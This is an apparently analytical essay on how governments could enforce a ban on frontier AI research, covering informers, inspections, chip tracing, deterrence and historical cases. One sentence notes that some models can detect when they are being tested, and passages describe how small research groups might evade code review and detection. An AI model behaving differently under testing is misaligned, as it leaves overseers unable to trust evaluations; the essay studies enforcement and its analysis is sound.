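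Khan's customers had a similar difficulty, even with designs in hand. Iran received its first centrifuge plans and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Libya had bought a lot of equipment by 2003 but still had no working enrichment plant. Diplomacy and trouble buying parts explain some of the delay, but both countries also lacked experience that the designs could not provide. Software is easier to transfer, because a computer carries out the instructions in working code and the recipient can run it the same day.

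Online groups have also done technical work without close personal ties. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, some using pseudonyms, and within a year it had released language models with up to 6 billion parameters. But it worked legally and recruited in public, and Google donated much of the computing power. An illegal group could work this way only if it gave up most of its secrecy or stayed small.

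The authorities would therefore have their best chance to stop a method while researchers were still developing it and had to talk, compare results and find chips. Once other people could run the finished method, the authorities would face a problem like Sci-Hub. Arresting the whole research group at that point would prevent it from making further discoveries, but the method might still spread.

### Whether researchers would publish anyway

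Some researchers would be tempted to reveal their work to gain recognition. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the esteem of other scientists is the main reward in science, which is why scientists fight over who made a discovery first. Researchers who keep a discovery secret earn little esteem for it and might later see someone else get the credit. Scher suggests that people who continued AI research might also post findings online for ideological reasons or organise events, which would make them easy to find.

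Anyone who thinks the ban is unjust has a further reason to act openly. Elbakyan gave interviews under her own name and defended Sci-Hub on principle. She could do so partly because she lived beyond the reach of American courts. A researcher in a country that enforced the ban would risk prison, so researchers whose governments protected them would probably be the most likely to publish under their own names.

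Others might publish under a false name. The inventor of Bitcoin, who called himself Satoshi Nakamoto, published a paper in 2008 and released the software the next year. He discussed it with other programmers online until about 2011, and nobody has conclusively identified him. This shows that an anonymous author can win enormous recognition and collaborate with strangers. It is weaker evidence that such an author could hide from a serious criminal investigation, because publishing Bitcoin was not a crime.

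Open publication would help the police find an author, but by then the method would be available to everyone, including people who had never contacted him. A network whose members published out of vanity might therefore be broken up quickly and still do more damage than one that kept its work secret. Secretive groups would delay the spread of their discoveries for a time, and each would have to rediscover much of what the others already knew.

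## How investigators would look for hidden research

Police broke up several networks after a slip or an outside tip gave them away. A government enforcing a research ban would also want methods it could use deliberately, and Scher lists 28 in his paper on verification. Eight are for finding or discouraging covert projects, twelve for supervising organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what monitored chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He thinks informers and ordinary intelligence work would probably do most to expose covert projects. Governments could start using both quickly, but many of the checks on chips need a lot of research first.

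Scher doubts that even all the proposed methods together would be enough. In a talk from the year before the paper, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he called verification of the research ban one of the weak points in MIRI's plan and described the methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

### Informers

An informer can tell investigators what a researcher is trying to discover, which no sensor can do. Legal and illegal work may run on the same machine with similar code, so an informer's report may be the only sign that anyone is breaking the law. Scher's model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

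Paying informers a share of the penalty works well when the offender is a bank. An underground researcher with 16 H100s may own nothing more valuable than the chips, which cost about $500,000. If the police sold them for that price, the informer would get between $50,000 and $150,000. Someone who reported a researcher with a single home computer would get almost nothing, so governments would have to pay fixed rewards for small cases out of their own funds.

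Article X of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly protects whistleblowers. It covers employees, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, and relatives and associates whom the report puts at risk. States may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them in retaliation, and contracts that require silence do not apply. Each state must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, with travel documents and secure transport. The November agreement has nearly the same terms.

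Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect an informer from his own government. They cite American precedents for the asylum offer, including a 1949 law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. They mention cash rewards only as an option, because paying informers might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

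Asylum would matter most to someone inside a secret government project. A member of an underground group in a country that enforces the ban can go to the local police, but he may fear prosecution for his own research. Article X forbids prosecuting him in retaliation for the report, but it does not clearly promise him immunity for what he did before it. American competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing ring who confesses, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. A research ban could offer the same immunity to the first member of an underground group who reports it.

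None of this helps against a person who works alone and tells nobody. Informers are also less likely in a group of close friends who all want AI to replace humanity than in a company with hundreds of staff, some of whom are only there for the salary.

### Known and unknown suspects

Intelligence agencies could watch people and organisations already known to have the relevant skills. Scher suggests intercepting their communications, checking financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and talking to people close to them. *Article IX* of the treaty adds routine monitoring of the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or work in related fields. The November agreement keeps the employment monitoring but leaves out whereabouts.

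Employment records might expose a covert state project. If twenty prominent researchers left their jobs in the same month and none appeared to take a new one, a foreign agency would want to know why. The same records would do little to help investigators find someone who writes payroll software all day and tests training methods at night, or a gifted student who has never worked in AI.

People whom nobody suspects are harder to find because the agencies must first identify possible suspects. Scher expects this search to resemble past searches for secret weapons programmes. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and other remote means, and banned interference with that monitoring. Both MIRI drafts adopt similar language. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but would not reveal somebody testing a new algorithm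 in a spare room.

Investigators could also read what researchers publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already analyses scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks this would carry over easily to AI. It would catch people who posted banned results on principle or out of vanity, but not those who kept quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Under a ban, a similar silence would reveal little, because every law-abiding researcher would stop publishing at once and the few who had gone underground would not stand out.

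### Interviews, searches and stings

Inspectors could ask researchers whether they had done banned work since the law took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and IAEA inspectors may question operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material. Under the proposed AI treaty, the new international agency would conduct the interviews. The November agreement has the United States and China conduct them and allows the researcher's own government to observe, to prevent mistreatment. But a researcher on a secret government project would be unlikely to confess in front of an official from that government.

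A researcher willing to risk prison is presumably willing to lie, so interviews would be more useful when investigators could check the answers against other evidence, such as bank records or statements from former colleagues.

Search warrants would give investigators access to notes, code and experiment logs. Scher thinks the warrants would have to be international, because a government might search its own researchers half-heartedly or use a search abroad as an excuse to spy. He suggests having them approved by an international judge accepted by the host country. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host may not refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

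MIRI's two drafts copy this idea but differ in who must approve an inspection. The treaty requires a majority of its council, while the November agreement requires consensus, so under the agreement the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In both, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may watch it and inspect anyone who leaves. That would prevent people from driving away with a rack of chips but might not stop them from erasing a disk. The drafts also limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country, which may be enough for suspected data centres but not for private homes. Domestic police would have to search homes, within whatever limits the national courts set.

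In a sting, officers would pretend to recruit for a covert project and see which researchers accepted, or pose as customers and see which chip owners offered to rent to them. Police have used stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people buying parts for weapons of mass destruction. A group that admitted only old friends would be hard to approach this way. Stings might still keep such a group small, because its members would know that any promising stranger could be a police officer.

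### Why screening everyone would mostly flag innocent people

Testing everybody in the field, rather than waiting for a tip, works badly when offenders are rare. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences break the ban, which is MIRI's rate of 0.1 percent, and the government has a test that flags 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 63 violators and miss seven, but it would also flag about 699 of the 69,930 innocent people. Only about one in twelve of the people flagged would have broken the ban.

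In general, if a fraction *b* of the group are violators, and the test flags a fraction *s* of them and a fraction *f* of innocent people, then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When the share of violators, *b*, is 0.001, even a small false-positive rate, *f*, produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Testing only the 5,000 people at top AI companies would not improve that ratio if the same share of them were violators.

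Real lie detectors are much worse than this imaginary test. The CIA and the National Security Agency give polygraph tests to all their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined 52 sets of laboratory data and found a median accuracy index of 0.86. This means that when one liar and one honest person are tested, the liar gets the more suspicious score about 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

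The number of people such a machine flags depends on the score chosen as the threshold for suspicion. The next table uses the same 70,000 people and assumes that the scores of liars and honest people follow normal curves of equal width.

| Test | Violators flagged, out of 70 | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test | 63 | 699 | 1 in 12 |
| Polygraph set to catch 90 percent of violators | 63 | About 28,000 | 1 in 450 |
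| Polygraph set to flag 1 percent of innocent people | About 15 | 699 | 1 in 48 |

Using the polygraph, the government would have to investigate 40 percent of the field or let most violators go. Results could be worse outside the laboratory, where violators would have time to practise beating the test. Scher still thinks weak signals have some use in prompting further investigation.

A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the imaginary test on the 762 people it had flagged would then leave about 57 violators and only 7 innocent people. But both tests might easily flag the same innocent person, such as someone who was nervous or ran AI models at home as a hobby.

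Investigators would be much more effective if they started with people who are more likely to be violators. If an informer named 100 people and 10 of them were violators, the hypothetical test would flag nine of the ten and probably one innocent person. Such a tip would help more than a large improvement in the test.

### Known companies and monitored chips

The twelve methods for declared organisations are meant to keep legal companies from doing banned research or giving cover to it. Article IX would place auditors inside selected organisations, especially former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from banned work. The United States has similarly stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would add software that reads a company's code and research documents and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors would not learn its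 trade secrets. Companies might also have to register research plans, submit results before publication, keep records for inspection, and have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned work was taking place. Scher thinks the signed statements would be cheap but useless against a highly competent violator.

The domestic agency that Article IX requires would also explain the rules to researchers and take reports of accidental discoveries. Someone who found a banned training method while working on a legal product would have a safe way to report it, and less excuse for keeping it.

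Testing a company's models could reveal a banned method indirectly. If a model became much better without more compute or any approved new method, inspectors would have reason to investigate. But nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Testing also requires access to the model, so it would miss a fully secret project.

Investigators could check monitored chips with programs that classify what the chips are doing from their power draw and memory use, much as cloud companies already look for customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. These programs might be able to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model, but telling banned research from permitted research would usually be much harder.

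Scher considers it especially valuable to review an operator's code before a large training run on monitored chips and allow only algorithms that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This review would block a run that used a new frontier AI method, even if investigators never found the person who invented it.

The check is probably the best way to deal with groups too small to find, since it affects them even if the police never learn they exist. A group might try to get past it by rewriting a new method to resemble an old one, and a clever reviewer might not notice. The check also doesn't cover hidden clusters. If the group gave its method to a government with a secret data centre, no inspector would read the code.

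### The comparison with uranium

MIRI's book website compares underground researchers to people who enrich uranium in a garage, and the comparison has reached Congress. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders wants penalties for building superintelligence comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A legislature can easily copy the penalties, but investigators looking for secret uranium work have physical evidence that AI research does not provide.

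Governments control nuclear material and watch for exports of the special equipment used to process it. Enrichment also leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can wipe off surfaces and analyse. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. Even so, it has needed intelligence from other countries to find undeclared enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium production in North Korea.

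Chips are the nearest thing to uranium in AI research, because developers need them and only a few factories make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimated how small a hidden data centre would have to be for investigators to have trouble finding it. They looked mainly at cooling equipment, which makes a data centre look different from other buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Equipment visible from outside | Chance of detection |
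|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign |

The limit of 10,000 is based on one analysis, which used a program to search satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Small clusters are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

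Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, they think investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, noise or visual surveillance would reveal a cluster on the seabed.

Investigators could also trace chips through sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is only about 5% of the total, but it would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

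An underground group with about 8 H100s would be far below any of these sizes, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster. He said in his talk that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home. A house that used as much as 16 homes might stand out in the power company's records, but the same machine in a small workshop or office probably would not. Finding it would also prove little, since owning it would be legal.

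The uranium comparison therefore works fairly well for a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, it is quite possible for governments to find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. The comparison works badly for a person who tests training methods at home. People rarely enrich uranium in garages partly because it is so hard to do there, not only because of policing. A researcher with a good idea and eight chips doesn't face that difficulty.

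### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union showed how large a secret research programme can become when a government protects it. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons. Two years later it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency for making vaccines, antibiotics and other microbial products. Biopreparat did make medicines, but it also bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, studied anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and kept factories ready to switch to military production in a war. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and by 1988 it had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities.

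Western governments had some grounds for suspicion. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But the West had no good account of Biopreparat until October 1989, more than 15 years after its creation, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed this after moving to the United States in 1992.

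Pasechnik's information did not immediately lead to proof. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to admit inspectors, who visited four sites in 1991. They found sterile production tanks and laboratories without equipment, and their hosts evaded questions or issued denials. An AI project could clear its premises much faster by deleting files and moving the chips, so an informer who brought copies of the code would be far more useful than one who could only describe the project.

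Biopreparat's history suggests that insiders can be slow to expose a covert state project. If it had employed 30,000 people throughout, it would have accumulated about 465,000 person-years of work before one person gave the West a detailed account. Most of the staff probably did not know the full purpose of their work, so this figure does not measure how often people reveal a secret they understand. But a secret AI project would need far fewer people, and it could hide inside a company with legal products, just as Biopreparat hid behind medical work. The Biological Weapons Convention gave foreign inspectors no routine right to visit such sites. The auditors, interviews and short-notice inspections that MIRI proposes would make such cover harder to maintain, unless the host government obstructed them.

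An underground group would lack the state protection that kept Biopreparat secret. The Soviet state guarded the buildings, paid the staff, controlled who could travel abroad and punished people who talked. Pasechnik had to flee the country to reach anyone who would act on what he knew. In a country that enforced the ban, a member of an underground group could call the police from home, and the police could search the other members' houses the same day.

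Such a group would also have far fewer people who could give it away and no factories to explain, so Biopreparat is poor evidence of whether ten friends could keep a secret for 15 years. It does suggest that the police should focus on informants. Western satellites and intelligence agencies failed to discover the size of a programme spread over 15 cities, so they are unlikely to find ten people with ordinary computers unless one of those people, or somebody close to them, talks.

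## What punishment can do against people determined to proceed

Making secret research easier to detect may also deter people from attempting it. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that expecting to be caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. But neither matters much to a person who cares more about the work than about staying free. A few well-known people in AI have said that they would accept a risk of human extinction, or have asked whether extinction would be so bad, and MIRI suspects that some of them would ignore a ban.

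### The chance of capture and the length of the sentence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. In its simplest form, a person offends if

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from the crime, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is how bad the punishment would be. Suppose a researcher would accept six months in prison, but no more, as the price of continuing her work. A 5 percent chance of a ten-year sentence costs her six months on average, so she could go either way. The government could tip the balance by catching more offenders or by lengthening the sentence, and in this version of the model it makes no difference which.

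Durlauf and Nagin compare policies with the same expected punishment, which is the chance of capture multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 1 percent chance of 20 years and a 20 percent chance of one year both come to about ten weeks. The government's costs differ, because a higher chance of capture takes more police and a longer sentence takes more prison places.

In *Deterrence*, Nagin restates the conclusion of his 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) reads the literature similarly, ranking the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

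Nagin concludes from five studies of imprisonment he finds convincing that adding time to a short sentence can deter people, but adding it to a long one does little or nothing. In an experiment with people who had not paid court fines, the threat of a short, imminent stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatened at least 25 years for a third serious offence, and people one conviction away from that sentence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who were further from it. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies looked for a drop in offending at the age when young people start to face adult courts, and neither found convincing evidence of one.

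This makes a research ban harder to enforce. The bill from Sanders and Casar allows up to 20 years in prison, but a law can't by itself raise the chance of capture, which may be very low for someone who works at home with a few chips. However, the evidence on deterrence comes mostly from crimes like robbery and car theft. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, notes in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. AI researchers would probably know the penalties they faced, and they have better careers to lose, so a long sentence might deter them somewhat more than it deters a car thief.

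Nagin offers one explanation for why getting caught matters. After an arrest, a person can lose friends, reputation and work whatever the court later decides, and these losses may be far worse than the official penalty. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* relies on a similar effect when it argues that algorithms would at least improve more slowly if people who continued the research lost their funding and their peers shunned them. But an arrest might even raise a researcher's standing among friends who thought the ban gravely wronged future generations.

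### When the goal is worth more than freedom

Becker's model can describe a fanatic if the gain includes the goal itself. Let *V* be the most years in prison he would accept to guarantee the creation of a superintelligence, and *s* the chance that his own work makes the difference. He carries on if *s* × *V* is greater than his expected sentence, *p* × *F*.

Suppose *V* is 40 years and he faces a 10 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, which is an average of two years in prison. If he thinks his work has a one in a hundred chance of making the difference, it is worth about five months to him, and he stops. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, it is worth four years, and he continues. The government would have to double the sentence to 40 years just to make him hesitate, and it could not increase the punishment much further, because nobody can serve more than the rest of his life. Making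 his success look less likely, which is called deterrence by denial, would work better. It can deter some people who are not afraid of prison, but not a man who badly overrates his own ideas.

Some people refuse to make such a calculation at all because they hold sacred values, which they will not trade for money or comfort. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Among people who held the issue sacred, adding a large material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violent opposition. Having the other side give up something it held sacred reduced both.

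The experiment tested rewards rather than penalties, and concerned land and nationhood. Nobody seems to have measured whether any AI researchers regard creating superintelligence as sacred. If some do, a longer prison sentence or a generous job offer probably wouldn't change their minds, and the offer might insult them.

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) disputes the idea that fanatics cannot be deterred. It points out that a terrorist campaign also needs financiers, suppliers and sympathetic governments, many of whom are less committed than the bombers. It also argues that governments can put a group's political goals at risk, which may matter to its members more than their lives. Its main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which wanted self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. According to the paper, the Front limited its cooperation with more extreme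 groups because that cooperation could have prevented a settlement.

Governments could also help or hinder someone who wants AI to replace humanity. MIRI itself thinks people should build superintelligence someday, once they understand far better how to do it. Someone who believed the ban would end once that happened might be willing to wait, especially if every secret project made governments extend it. Someone who expected the ban to last forever, or to outlast them, would have no reason to wait.

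### What people in AI have said

*Why a research ban?* claims that some people in the AI industry "proudly declare that humanity should die to AIs" and that they might push on whatever anyone else says. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that prominent scientists and executives have called the destruction of humanity acceptable for the sake of progress. As evidence, it cites another page on the book's website, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, which names two people.

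One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI learns from rewards. He asked an audience to imagine that AIs took over and killed everyone, and asked, "is it so bad?" He thought it arrogant to assume the human form should last forever. The other is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to a New York Times account of a conversation with Elon Musk, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans.

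Sutton also opposes much AI regulation. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he told a Singapore audience to "resist the calls for centralised control", because he fears that the authorities would abuse their power. He prefers decentralised cooperation. The abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that humans should not resist AI's rise, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes him urging people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This is all advice about politics and attitudes, and he does not say in any of these sources that he would break a ban.

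Hugo de Garis, who designed "artificial brains" at Utah State University, comes closer to MIRI's description. In a 2001 draft of his book, *The Artilect War*, he divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines even if the machines might exterminate people, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he writes, and he describes a religious awe that drives him to continue. Yet he says he wrote the book because humanity should have the choice to stop the Cosmists before they get too far. He continued his own work at the time because he thought machines near human level were decades away. He predicts that other Cosmists will fight any attempt to stop them, in a war that kills billions.

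De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build godlike machines despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but he reports in a later paper that the result was usually between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about these machines, and they risked nothing by raising a hand. The votes suggest that sympathy for the goal is fairly common in such audiences, but they don't show that half of them would risk prison for it.

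Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 post on his blog, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and argues that too much regulation slows the progress of civilisation. It encourages people to work directly on moving intelligence into machines, but proposes nothing illegal. Some sympathisers disagree with parts of it. For example, a commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* likes some of the movement's ambitions but thinks the substrate "might matter quite a bit".

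| Who | On AI replacing people | On regulation | On breaking a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Asks whether it would be so bad | Opposes centralised control | No statement |
| Page, as the New York Times reported | Expects the best intelligence to win | No statement | No statement |
| De Garis | Would accept the risk | Wants humanity to be able to stop the builders | Predicts that others will fight |
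| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | No allegiance to biology | Opposes over-regulation | No statement |

MIRI's claim that these people "might" drive forward is a guess about how they would behave, and its stronger summary of their views goes beyond most of the quotations. But the lack of open threats is only slightly reassuring, because no ban exists yet to defy, and anyone seriously planning to break one would have good reason to keep quiet.

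### Custody, seizure and helpers

Imprisonment can still interrupt the work of a researcher whom the threat of prison does not deter. Suppose police have a yearly chance *p* of catching him while he is free, and each time he serves *T* years and then starts again. Over a long career he spends a share *pT*/(1 + *pT*) of his time in custody.

| Yearly chance of capture | Share of career in custody with 5-year sentences | With 20-year sentences |
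|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5% | 17% |
| 10 percent | 33% | 67% |

Long sentences do more to keep determined offenders locked up than to deter new ones. Criminologists usually consider this wasteful, partly because offending drops steeply at about age 35, so prisons end up holding people who would have stopped anyway. A researcher motivated by belief in the work might not stop at that age. His knowledge might also stay current longer than it would today, because a successful ban would keep the field from advancing much while he was in prison. Even so, with a 1 percent chance of capture, he would spend most of his life free.

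The police can deny a determined researcher chips without knowing who he is. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and MIRI thinks most countries would need over a decade to copy the whole supply chain. Being willing to go to prison doesn't make that any easier. But if a ban left small clusters legal, he could still use them to test many ideas. Denying him chips would mostly affect the large training runs he needed to turn those ideas into a frontier model.

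A fanatic would also need help, and his helpers might be much easier to deter. An investor, a chip dealer or a server owner is usually after money and can lose it. If a dealer would make $20,000 from an illegal sale, a 20 percent chance of a $200,000 fine would make the sale a losing one on average. Trager and Zagorcheva make this point about financiers, and it means that Becker's model may work well for most of the people around a fanatic even if it fails for him. Some helpers would not know what they were helping with, as the managers of Khan's factory in Malaysia claimed they had not, so the law would have to require dealers to find out who their customers were.

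### The risk of asking

An organiser who needs colleagues has to reveal something to people who may turn him in. Suppose 5 percent of the people he approaches accept, 5 percent report him, and the other 90 percent refuse and say nothing. Those who say nothing only take up his time. Among the rest, acceptance and a report are equally likely, so he has a one in two chance of gaining each new recruit before someone reports him. The chance of gaining five recruits before any report is (1/2)^5, so about three in a hundred organisers who tried would succeed.

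If a share *a* of the people a recruiter asks accept and a share *r* report him, the chance that he gains *k* recruits before anyone reports him is (*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*. This chance depends heavily on whom he asks.

| Accept | Report | Chance of five recruits before any report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 78% |

A careful organiser would start with close friends who already thought the ban was wrong, since they would be more likely to accept and less likely to report him. He could also test people gradually by complaining about the ban over dinner, which is legal and would leave someone who reacted badly with nothing to tell the police. The coin toss describes an organiser who sends job offers to strangers, so it shows why a secret group would find it hard to grow beyond its own circle, but it is much less useful for judging whether five old friends could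 start one.

The model also assumes that every report ends the project. Police may ignore a vague tip or lack the evidence to act on it. Many people who disapprove never report anything, as happened with the first gene-edited babies.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 so that they would resist HIV. Health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited genetically manipulating human embryos for reproduction but set no criminal penalty. He and his colleagues recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and they forged the ethical approval for the trial.

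Several scientists abroad knew of He Jiankui's plans. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor in Texas, took part in the project. At Stanford, Stephen Quake, William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus all knew something of them, and Porteus said he had sharply told him not to go ahead. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, received an email in April 2018 announcing the pregnancy. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more. None of these scientists raised the alarm publicly before the birth. They had no clear authority to report to, and some assumed their advice had worked.

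The project became public largely because He wanted recognition. He had hired a publicist, recorded videos and given the Associated Press early access for a planned announcement. On 25 November, MIT Technology Review revealed the trial after finding documents that his team had posted in a Chinese clinical trials registry. He released his videos within hours and defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong three days later.

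In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. By then a third edited child had been born, from a second pregnancy. In March 2021 a new Chinese law took effect that made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

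In the five years after the conviction, no other scientist announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had said in 2019 that he wanted to repeat the experiment, but he did not announce a pregnancy. The prison sentence may have helped deter others, along with worldwide condemnation and the danger of harming a child. Prison only interrupted He Jiankui's own work. After his release in April 2022, he went back to gene editing and proposed research on embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease, promising to obey the rules this time.

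An AI researcher would be harder to stop than He Jiankui in several ways. He Jiankui needed a clinic, embryologists and willing parents, and his success produced children he could hardly hide for good. Someone who found a better training method would need none of those people. But the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's project would not have been punished for silence or rewarded for speaking. If a ban had given them a clear office to call and offered informers rewards and immunity, one of them might have reported the project months before the twins were born.

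### Paying people to stop, and the cost of harsh penalties

A government can also reduce the temptation to break a ban by paying AI researchers to do other work. The main precedent is the science centres that employed former Soviet weapons researchers, and some evidence suggests that they helped. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But these answers are weak evidence of what the scientists would do, and those who won grants may have differed from the rest to begin with.

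The money also reached people who posed little danger. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects it reviewed under a similar Energy Department programme had never claimed any experience with weapons. Payments suit people who are mainly worried about money, as many Soviet weapons scientists were in the 1990s, but a leading AI researcher may already be rich.

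Very harsh sentences can also rally support for the offender. Ross Ulbricht, who created the dark-web drug market Silk Road, received life in prison without parole in 2015. His supporters campaigned for his release for almost ten years, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. Ladegaard (2018) found that sales on another dark-web market rose after news coverage of the sentence. The coverage may have advertised such markets, but there was no sign that the sentence deterred users.

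A researcher imprisoned for life over a few pages of mathematics would make a much more sympathetic martyr than a drug dealer. His friends would also be more reluctant to turn him in, and in the recruitment example, a group becomes possible when a smaller share of people report it. If small offences carried nearly the maximum penalty, someone who had already tested a banned method would have little to lose by giving it to a covert project with thousands of chips. Moderate penalties for minor offences, with the harshest reserved for people who tried to build a frontier model, would give offenders a reason to stop early.

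### Governments that shelter researchers

A researcher could also avoid punishment by moving to a country that would not prosecute him. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* praises the idea of an "archipelago of network states", new communities with different rules that would compete for members. An existing government that wanted its own superintelligence would be a more practical host, since it could offer money, chips and colleagues. MIRI admits this is a serious problem for its proposed agreement. So few people can advance frontier AI that a handful could make a large difference to a foreign programme.

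MIRI argues that such a programme would be short of chips. American companies design most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, while Korean and American firms dominate the advanced memory the chips need. A coalition that included these countries, China and the Netherlands could refuse to supply anyone outside it. The chips a host country already owned would gradually wear out, and it could not run jobs remotely on the coalition's monitored clusters.

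Researchers would risk arrest for banned work even if they did it abroad, and the coalition would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. Well-paid jobs in safer research at home would make researchers more expensive to hire. The coalition could also let member countries use its supervised clusters, sanction countries that refused to join, and ban imports of their AI services. If a project still seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition could launch cyberattacks and finally seize or destroy the hardware.

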